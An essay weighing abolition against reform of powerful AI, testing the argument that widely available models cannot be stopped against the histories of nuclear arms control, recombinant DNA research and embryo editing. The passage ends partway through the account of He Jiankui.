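# Banning or Reforming Powerful AI: Can a Technology Be Stopped Once It Is Widely Available?

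## Two strategies toward a dangerous technology, and the argument from availability

People who consider a technology dangerous can seek to abolish it or reform it. Abolition aims to end the technology, or a defined class of it, permanently, while reform aims to let it continue under rules that change how people build, sell or use it. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), abolitionists want governments to prohibit the most powerful systems, including kinds that nobody has built yet. Reformists want safety tests, liability, taxes or public ownership. Many of them hold that a ban has become unrealistic because developers have already put capable AI models on the internet for anyone to download.

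The argument from availability is partly a claim about history. Governments, scientists and industries have tried to stop nuclear weapons, gene splicing, alcohol, ozone-destroying chemicals, encryption and file sharing, with very different results. How closely AI resembles each of these depends a good deal on which part of AI someone wants to stop.

### A range of positions

Some policies fall between abolition and reform. A phase-out has the same aim as abolition but takes effect slowly. Pennsylvania's 1780 act against slavery, for example, promised freedom at age 28 to children born after it passed. A moratorium is a temporary halt, with or without a stated condition for ending it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking for AI development to pause for at least six months, until people could address the risk to human survival. Prospect's *Want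 to stop harmful tech?* (2023) called that proposal "weak tea" compared with the danger the letter described.

A thought experiment on ZNetwork, a left-wing site, imagines a switch with three positions: AI development continues as before, pauses until an independent agency imposes an acceptable plan, or shuts down. Someone who expects a good plan within a year and someone who expects none ever to appear could both choose the pause, but the second person has in effect chosen abolition. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, use "bans" to include temporary moratoria that allow time for safety research. If that research produced reliable ways to control advanced AI, they would much prefer using them to a blanket ban.

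Positions also differ in scope. In 2020 the American Institute of Architects barred its members from designing spaces for execution or prolonged solitary confinement, but still allowed them to design other parts of prisons. Similarly, a person can be an abolitionist about superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) and a reformist about the chatbots already on sale.

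### Where the vocabulary comes from

The words come from campaigns against slavery and, later, prisons. Parliament outlawed the British slave trade in 1807, and the leading campaigners expected slavery itself to die out afterwards. The society they founded in 1823 had "Mitigation and Gradual Abolition" in its name. A year later, Elizabeth Heyrick's *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* called gradualism a "wily artifice" of the slaveholder. She argued that people feel an evil most strongly when they first learn of it, and that a slow timetable lets the feeling fade into "gradual indifference", reasoning that would apply to many other causes.

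Heyrick also faced an early argument similar to the one from availability. By banning its own subjects from the slave trade, she wrote, England had only transferred its share to other countries. She still opposed settling for a milder form of slavery. She thought other nations would ignore British appeals as long as Britain itself kept slaves. She also asked households to stop buying West Indian sugar, estimating that slavery there would end if one person in ten did so. Parliament passed its abolition act in 1833, and the preface to an 1838 Boston reprint credits her pamphlet with converting the gradualists, though the publisher had a commercial interest in promoting it.

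The parallel between slavery and technology is limited. Slavery violates the rights of the enslaved regardless of its consequences, and Heyrick refused to let the planters' losses "weigh a feather" against emancipation. The case against a technology usually rests on its consequences, so opponents of AI can use her strategy more easily than her moral argument.

Prison abolitionists, who took up the word "abolition" in the twentieth century, had to decide what to do while prisons still stood. Prospect describes a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that set out to improve the algorithms used to recommend whether a defendant should go free before trial. Community organisers persuaded Chelsea Barabas, a doctoral student on the team, that a better algorithm would still support an unjust system. The team then modelled judges instead of defendants, estimating the risk that a judge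 would unlawfully deprive somebody of liberty. The argument against this kind of refusal is harm reduction, the view that if prisons will exist anyway, somebody should make them less cruel.

The Austrian-French theorist André Gorz had already looked for a way between the two. In a book published in French in 1964 and in English in 1967, he criticised both socialists who waited for a revolution that never came and social democrats who were content with whatever Parliament would grant. He proposed "non-reformist reforms", which are "determined not in terms of what can be, but what should be" (Engler and Engler, 2021, *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution*). Such a reform brings an immediate gain and shifts power, so that the next demand is easier to win. Gorz admitted that whether a reform qualifies depends on context. A programme to build 500,000 homes could weaken private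 landowners if the state expropriated the land, but strengthen them if it did not. Akbar (2023), in *Non-Reformist Reforms and Struggles over Life, Death, and Democracy*, follows the idea from Gorz to the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore and on to present-day movements, and Morgan, in *Abolition in the Interstices*, calls it an invaluable framework for prison abolitionists.

AI rules can also serve both reform and a ban. For example, a law might require the owners of large computing centres to register every big training run. Companies could keep building AI systems, so the law would look like ordinary reform, but it would also give the government the list of sites it would need if it ever decided to enforce a halt.

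### What people can copy

A powerful AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers process enormous quantities of text and other data, predict what comes next, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training one of the most capable models, known as frontier models, takes very many specialised chips, but running the finished model to answer a question, called inference, takes few.

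A hosted model stays on its developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer can refuse a request, close an account or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file containing the model's weights. Whoever downloads the file can run the model offline, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. People often loosely call these models "open source", though developers may publish the weights without the training data.

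The amount of computing hardware needed for a given ability also falls quickly. Toner observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

### The argument in premises

Reformists seldom set the argument out in full. Reconstructed, it runs as follows.

1. The technology is useful, so people will go on wanting it.
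2. Developers have released enough of it openly that nobody can take it back.
3. A stop binds only the developers it names.
4. Others will therefore carry on, with the released copies or with models of their own.
5. So the only realistic course is to shape the technology.

Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu rely on the first two premises in *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* (Undark, 2026). They compare "Zero AI" to abstinence-only sex education and to the attempt to eliminate Covid-19 by lockdown, and call it naive to think anyone could keep billions of people from a widely available tool that makes their lives easier. Schneier and Sanders add the international premise in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), where they argue that China's success with open-weight models shows that any pledge to scale back deployment is futile. The security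 technologist Bruce Schneier goes furthest in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), calling every attempt at control futile, including a pause in research.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third describes only one kind of stop, a developer-focused stop, which binds the companies building AI models but does not restrict the people who hold copies or the supply of chips. A treaty that covered chip factories in several countries would bind many more people, and premise 3 would no longer describe it. It is doubtful that governments could agree on such a treaty, but the existence of downloadable files does not settle whether they could.

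A stop might still gain time even if others carry on. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. If restriction gains no more time than that, they argue, governments should urgently invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand attacks and accidents. Toner is just as doubtful about keeping models out of people's hands, but she values the interval more. She calls it an adaptation buffer, a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. The figure of a few months also describes a world without a stop. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the short gap to open-weight models and to frontier companies selling access over the internet, and a stop could end those sales.

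The premises also count against reform. Someone who can run a downloaded model despite a ban can also run it despite a safety rule. Schneier and Sanders want higher taxes on profits, strict enforcement of antitrust law, and a requirement that companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI. These measures also bind only companies within a government's reach. Schneier and Sanders can reply that the measures do good even with partial coverage, because they target concentrated wealth and power and need not reach every copy of a model. A reformist who mainly fears a cyberattack or an engineered disease cannot say the same, and is pushed toward resilience, which works no matter who holds the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes resilience the overarching approach to catastrophic risks and warns that drastic interventions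 would make matters worse.

### Four things a stop could aim at

"Stopping AI" can mean deleting existing copies, preventing their use, preventing their improvement, or preventing anyone from building stronger successors. The argument from availability differs in strength against each of these goals.

The argument from availability is close to conclusive against an attempt to eliminate existing copies of open-weight models. Officials would have to find and erase a file on an unknown number of private drives in every country, and one surviving copy would be enough to restore the rest. The argument is weaker for hosted models, since their developers know where the weights are.

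Use is easier to restrict than availability, because a law can bind users without controlling copies of the software. A police force or a bank keeps records, answers to courts and has something to lose, so it may obey a ban even when the software is easy to download. A private person at home is far harder to monitor, so a ban on use works well on institutions but badly on individuals who mean harm.

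People who hold the weights can also improve the model by training it further on new material, or by adding software that lets it search, write programs and check its own work. This costs far less than training a frontier model from scratch, and a developer-focused stop would not prevent it. How far such improvement can go without a large supply of chips is an empirical question, and much of the case for or against a developer-focused stop depends on the answer.

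The argument from availability is weakest against a stop on stronger successors. A downloaded file contains a model that somebody has already trained. To build a much stronger one, a group must still assemble chips, electricity and engineers on a scale that is hard to hide. The AI researcher David Krueger, who wants "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities", targets this stage. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* he suggests that the most robust way to end the race would be to stop producing advanced AI chips. An abolitionist of this kind can accept that AI is useful and that the released copies are permanent. Existing models do make successors easier to build, though, because they help engineers write code and run experiments. If the price of a given ability also keeps falling as fast as Toner describes, the amount of hardware needed to build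 a dangerous model will fall too, and a limit on successors would need tightening over the years.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what scholars now call the dilemma of control. In a technology's early stages, a society could still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this happens because people and institutions adjust to the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it emerge and obstruct control. Chesterman (2025) applies the dilemma to AI in *Silicon Sovereigns*. Governments that regulate too little may expose their citizens to risk, and those that regulate too much may limit innovation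 or drive it abroad.

The argument from availability concerns an extreme case of the late half of this dilemma, in which people already depend on the technology and its copies can no longer be recalled. Superintelligence falls in the early half. Because nobody depends on it yet, a ban would disrupt comparatively little, but supporters must argue for the ban before they can point to the harm. Abolitionists and reformists can therefore both be right about the kind of AI they each have in mind.

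Collingridge thought late control was possible. Genus and Stirling complain that many scholars cite his dilemma but skip his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment and preferring decisions that a society can later correct. He distrusted systems built from a few very large, capital-intensive units because they leave little room to change course. AI complicates that advice. Many small models on private computers spare a society from depending on one supplier, but nobody can switch them all off, whereas an inspector can find and close a giant data centre.

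### Five questions for each case

Whether a stop can hold depends on features that differ from one technology to the next. Five questions bring them out.

- How many makers are there? A government can inspect a handful of factories. It cannot inspect every kitchen.
- Does production need a scarce input? If it does, the input may form a chokepoint, a stage that few actors control and where officials can therefore enforce a rule. Enriched uranium is one such input, and advanced AI chips may be another.
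- Can outsiders see a breach? Each party to a ban will suspect the others of cheating unless it has some way to check, and a party that suspects cheating has a reason to cheat first.
- What does a copy cost? A second bomb needs its own uranium. A second copy of a file needs only disk space, so a single leak can undo years of restraint.
- Is there a substitute? People who can get most of the benefit in another way lose little by a ban and have less reason to evade it. For some work an older or narrower AI model may do nearly as well as a frontier model, and that would make a limit on stronger successors easier to bear than a ban on AI altogether.

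## Nuclear weapons: a failed plan to abolish them, then limits on their spread

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had fewer than twenty. Abolishing them later would have meant removing more bombs and persuading more governments to give them up. Governments spent the second half of that year discussing how to end national ownership of the bomb, but they failed to agree. They accepted more lasting limits later, when there were tens of thousands of warheads.

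### The Baruch Plan

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the plan to a report that a US State Department committee completed in March 1946. The diplomat Dean Acheson chaired the committee with David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its consultants. Its members did not want to ban nuclear energy outright, because it promised cheap electricity and new medicines as well as bombs. They also doubted that inspectors alone could stop a country from cheating, so they proposed international ownership.

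Under the plan, the United Nations would create an Atomic Development Authority to own every uranium mine and every plant that made fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. The authority would also take over all research with military uses. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. Scientists wrongly thought this was possible. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no government would gain a decisive lead by seizing the plants on its soil if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end.

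President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present American policy to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress found him acceptable. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). He had altered the scheme by returning mining and refining to private industry, and he wanted a survey of Soviet resources first, before the United States revealed anything comparable. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, which no country could veto. Oppenheimer's group had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

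Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan closer, on paper, to pure abolition. Every party would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any it had within three months after the treaty took effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have had to disarm first and then rely on Soviet promises. Historians think Moscow made the offer for propaganda and did not expect Washington to accept it.

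In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

### Why the plan failed

Any handover had to happen in stages, and each stage favoured one side. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Washington, he said, wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the process.

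Inspection raised a similar problem. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union. The Soviets had reason to fear this, because during the American nuclear monopoly several US generals favoured a preventive war, and even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and pacifist, called for threatening one. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's existence.

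Neither government wanted a deal very much. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb programme, believed the Soviet Union had only poor uranium and would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to exploit it quickly. The United States was secretly trying to corner the world's high-grade deposits. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years and that nobody could monopolise the raw material. The Soviet test came just under five years after their memo and surprised most American planners. The case shows that a government can badly overestimate how long its control of a chokepoint will last.

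Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would not have saved it, though they caution against generalising from a single episode. The number of bombs was not one of those obstacles, so wide availability cannot explain the plan's failure. A ban limited to AI systems that nobody has built yet would avoid the problem of existing copies, but it would still face the mistrust that defeated the plan.

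People who worry about superintelligence have drawn different lessons from the episode. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and recommends making it politically easier for them to do so. A blog post, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The agreements governments reached after 1946 fit the blog post's view better.

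### A bargain instead of a ban

The UN dissolved its commission in 1952. Five years later governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gave the agency its main job. Under the treaty, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 kept their weapons and promised not to help others get them. All other members accepted a ban on acquiring them. In return they received access to civil nuclear technology and a commitment from every party to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, with no deadline.

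Under the IAEA's safeguards, a country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. They check whether enough is missing to make one bomb, an amount the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A serious gap in this system became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret programme alongside its declared plants. The agency then obtained wider rights of access, but only in countries that agreed to them.

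Test bans hinder countries from improving nuclear weapons more than from building them. A country can build a crude uranium bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the one it dropped on Hiroshima, but engineers can hardly trust an untested compact hydrogen warhead. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they continued testing underground. The UN adopted a complete ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force because the United States, China and several other states that must ratify it have not done so. Seismometers can detect a sizeable underground explosion from another continent, so governments can seldom test in secret.

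The two superpowers also limited their own arsenals. The first SALT agreement capped missile launchers in 1972, and in 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to abolish a whole class of weapon, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under each other's inspection. The ban lasted about three decades, but both countries still knew how to build the missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and Russia has since fielded a new missile in the banned range and fired it, with conventional warheads, at Ukraine.

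These agreements succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed, partly because they required less of the powerful states. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

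### Fewer nuclear states and fewer warheads

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine. The number of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that 12,187 remained in January 2026. The breakdown below comes from SIPRI (2026), and its count of usable warheads excludes those awaiting dismantling.

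| State | Position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Usable warheads | All warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Recognised nuclear state | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | Recognised nuclear state | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | Recognised nuclear state | 620 | 620 |
| France | Recognised nuclear state | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | Recognised nuclear state | 225 | 225 |
| India | Never joined | 190 | 190 |
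| Pakistan | Never joined | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | Never joined | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | Announced its withdrawal in 2003 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | | 9,745 | 12,187 |

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had made six bombs and begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction. By then the war in neighbouring Angola was winding down, and his government wanted to end the country's isolation. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme two years later. Inspectors then compared the enrichment plant's production records with the uranium that remained. This check could work because each bomb had used kilograms of uranium enriched at a known plant. Inspectors could not account for copies of an AI model in the same way, because copying a file uses up no such material.

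The treaty is only part of the reason that nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than Kennedy forecast. American security guarantees removed much of the motive for West Germany and Japan to build them, and many countries never wanted a bomb. But without inspections, all of these countries would have had more reason to worry about what their neighbours were building.

Some of these gains are now eroding. Kristensen and Korda find that the world's total number of warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. The number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in a year, although part of the increase comes from a new estimate of Russia's forces. All nine nuclear-armed states are strengthening their arsenals.

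New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, broadly those on long-range missiles and bombers. Its expiry also ended the official declarations from which outsiders learned how many warheads each side had deployed. Lewis and Stein (2026), in the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin still said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen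 in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and made no plan for arms control talks. China refuses three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but its members struggle to agree on anything new. Their review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, after the 2015 and 2022 conferences had failed because of regional disputes (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Six months later, Khotcholava (2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on*) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, the three parts of the treaty's bargain.

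### The abolitionists' treaty

Many countries without nuclear weapons lost patience with this bargain. In July 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids making, possessing or using the weapons under any circumstances. It took effect in January 2021. Kawasaki (2026), a Japanese campaigner, counts 75 parties and another 25 countries that have signed but not ratified, together more than half the world's states (*核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*). None of the nine nuclear powers has joined, and neither has Japan.

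The abolitionists' main argument is that any arsenal, however well managed, could one day be used. In a message to the treaty's first review conference, quoted in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "total elimination is the only guarantee" against another nuclear attack. Abolitionists also accuse the nuclear powers of keeping only half the bargain of 1970, because all five are buying new weapons more than fifty years after promising to negotiate disarmament. Heyrick made much the same complaint about gradual emancipation. Campaigners hope that a ban will stigmatize the weapons before their owners agree to give them up, as happened with landmines.

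The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they would never join the treaty banning nuclear weapons. They argued that it ignored the threats that make nuclear deterrence necessary and would not eliminate a single weapon. So far it has not, because it binds only countries that had no nuclear weapons. Its members are still discussing how to verify disarmament if a nuclear power joins, a problem that Baruch and Gromyko left unsolved. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), the treaty's review conference closed on 4 December 2026 with a declaration and a decision to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but did not settle the mechanism's long-term funding.

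Supporters of step-by-step arms control may also be dissatisfied with the steps. After the Shenzhen summit, Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the leaders' statement that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war, but said "we need much more than rhetoric".

### Fissile material, chips and weights

Knowledge of how to build a bomb spread almost at once. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the bomb project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union more information. The American public believed in a single "atomic secret", although scientists kept explaining that the basic science was public and that the hard part was industrial. Soviet engineers had the Smyth Report, but in 1946 they were still struggling to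 build an experimental reactor and to separate uranium isotopes on a large scale.

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and weapons designers usually want around 90 per cent. Raising the share takes long chains of centrifuges or, in the 1940s, enormous factories. Plutonium is made in reactors, and workers must extract it chemically from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Plants for either process are expensive, few companies make the specialised parts, and traces of the material can reveal them. By monitoring the material, governments could slow the spread of bombs even after the designs had leaked.

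The method has weaknesses. A lawful civil programme can bring a country close to a weapon, because enriching uranium to the 4 or 5 per cent that most power stations need takes roughly two-thirds of the work required for a bomb. The method also depends on inspectors having access. In 2026 the IAEA said it had lost continuous knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium, while Tehran said war had made inspections impossible, Arete News reports.

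Advanced AI chips resemble fissile material in some of these respects, and proposals to monitor the chips build on this resemblance. The chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make them. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that governments can therefore control computing hardware in ways that they cannot control data or algorithms. Baker, whom Hatz also reviews, thinks that states could reduce the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty to levels they have handled in the nuclear case if they focus on hardware and prepare the methods early.

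Chips differ from uranium in ways that make control harder. They give off no radiation, so a hidden stock is harder to find, and ordinary businesses want them in huge numbers. Nuclear inspectors can use the same threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium for decades, but an AI regulator would have to keep lowering its limit as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

The nuclear comparison fits model weights less well. Someone who stole a bomb design in 1946 still needed a reactor and years of work, as the Soviet programme did, whereas someone who copies a model's weights already has the finished product. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues see no direct nuclear parallel to the risk of copied weights and accept that it could undermine controls on hardware. Controls on fissile material are therefore a useful guide to stopping developers from building stronger models, but they offer almost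 no guidance on recalling models already released.

Hatz finds that the nuclear analogy supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, offers warnings about approaches that have already failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to work like a bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues take the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals will not accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead. Many of the works Hatz reviews criticise the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI", because software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

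Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which affects whether rivals would agree to a limit. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security, so Washington and Moscow could cap their arsenals without giving up much. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. A government that expects each improvement to bring a further military or economic advantage gives up much more by accepting a cap, and has more to fear from a rival who secretly ignores it.

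## Gene splicing and edited babies: research halted before it spread

Biologists have twice tried to stop a use of genetics before anyone had a product to sell, whereas governments began to discuss abolishing nuclear weapons only after the weapons existed. In 1974 biologists postponed certain gene-splicing experiments, and seven months later they agreed to resume most of them under safety rules. Since 2015 leading scientists have urged doctors not to start pregnancies with genetically edited embryos. One researcher did so anyway in 2018, but most others have refrained.

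### The experiments that scientists postponed

In gene splicing, or recombinant DNA work, researchers join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. They often insert a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. The bacteria can then produce many copies of the gene, and sometimes the substance it codes for, such as insulin. The usual host was *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. Biologists at a 1973 conference therefore worried that an altered strain might escape and do harm.

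On 26 July 1974, *Science* published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer et al., 1974), a letter from eleven scientists. Several of them, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped develop gene splicing. They asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to have the hazards studied and guidelines written.

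Nobody could have enforced this request, and many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It was also narrow, and other gene splicing could continue, although the letter urged caution with animal DNA.

### From a halt to rules

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the work should proceed with adequate safeguards. It described four levels of containment and matched them to types of experiment.

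| Level | Intended for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low risk | New kinds of organism that should not be much more harmful than the original | Staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate risk | Experiments that might produce a significant disease agent or ecological disruption | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened host bacteria |
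| High risk | Experiments whose product could cause severe disease or disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air |

The organisers trusted biological barriers most, meaning host bacteria too fragile to survive outside the laboratory and plasmids that could not move to other hosts. Researchers using such hosts in moderate-risk laboratories could now splice DNA from animal viruses, which the 1974 letter had asked them not to do. Toxin genes and DNA from highly dangerous pathogens remained off limits, as did batches of more than ten litres if the spliced DNA could make something harmful.

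The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, with physical containment levels labelled P1 to P4. At first the guidelines bound only NIH-funded research. Other federal agencies then adopted them, and most companies chose to comply (Johnson, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, 1982). Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, thought he could not wait any longer. He wrote that the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists" and that some communities were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves (Fredrickson, *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*).

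Some politicians and campaigners wanted to go further. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, but none reached the floor of either house. At least one proposal would have stopped all the research until somebody had assessed the risk. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued to stop the research altogether.

Meanwhile the case for strict rules was weakening. Specialists in infection thought *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted them sooner. He thought the guidelines needed revising within six months, but the revision took two and a half years because the NIH had included no procedure for changing them. The new version, in force from January 1979, exempted many experiments. In July 1981 the NIH exempted work with K-12, which about 80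 per cent of studies used. By then David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, had co-written a proposal to make the rules voluntary. The NIH's advisers rejected it, and the 1982 guidelines stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

### What the scientists gave up

The 1974 moratorium led to reform, as the scientists who proposed it intended. They asked for a halt only until researchers had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and they wanted to get back to work. They also had a political motive. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg recalling that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions" on their field, and *Pathogen Security* credits scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting first. An abolitionist could reasonably conclude that a moratorium run by the people it restrains is partly a way to prevent a ban. But the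 moratorium did produce rules, which would probably have come later or as a patchwork of local laws without it.

Several conditions made the pause easier. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders met at the same conferences. Most of the affected research depended on public money, so funders could later withhold grants from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Scientists also coordinated across borders, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization advised on guidelines in both the United States and Western Europe. By contrast, the companies that received the 2023 open letter on AI were already competing for customers.

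Commercial pressure was weak in 1974. A year later, Berg and colleagues wrote that the new methods still had no practical application. Boyer co-founded Genentech, a company built on gene splicing, in 1976. Most firms complied with the NIH guidelines, so restraint was possible despite business interest. But the guidelines let those firms continue their work, so their compliance is poor evidence that they would have accepted a lasting ban.

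The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect a month after Asilomar, aimed at permanent abolition. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses it alongside the scientists' conference. The convention forbids countries to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but it created no inspection body. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme for years. It had a military motive to break a binding agreement, whereas the biologists who kept a voluntary promise for seven months had little to gain from cheating.

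### Edited embryos and He Jiankui

CRISPR, a gene-editing tool introduced in 2012, lets researchers cut DNA at a chosen place. When doctors edit a patient's blood or liver cells, the patient's children normally don't inherit the change. Editing a newly fertilised egg is called heritable (or germline) editing because the change can reach every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations.

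In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore urged scientists to hold back from using gene editing in people. *Trust in Science* notes that the group presented Asilomar as the start of the same discussion. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to go ahead without better evidence of safety and broad agreement in society, but laboratory research could continue. Congress also began adding to its annual spending bills a rider of about 100 words that stops the US drug regulator from considering any trial involving edited embryos.

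In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court later revealed that there was a third child. He spent three years in prison and was fined three million yuan, then about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*.

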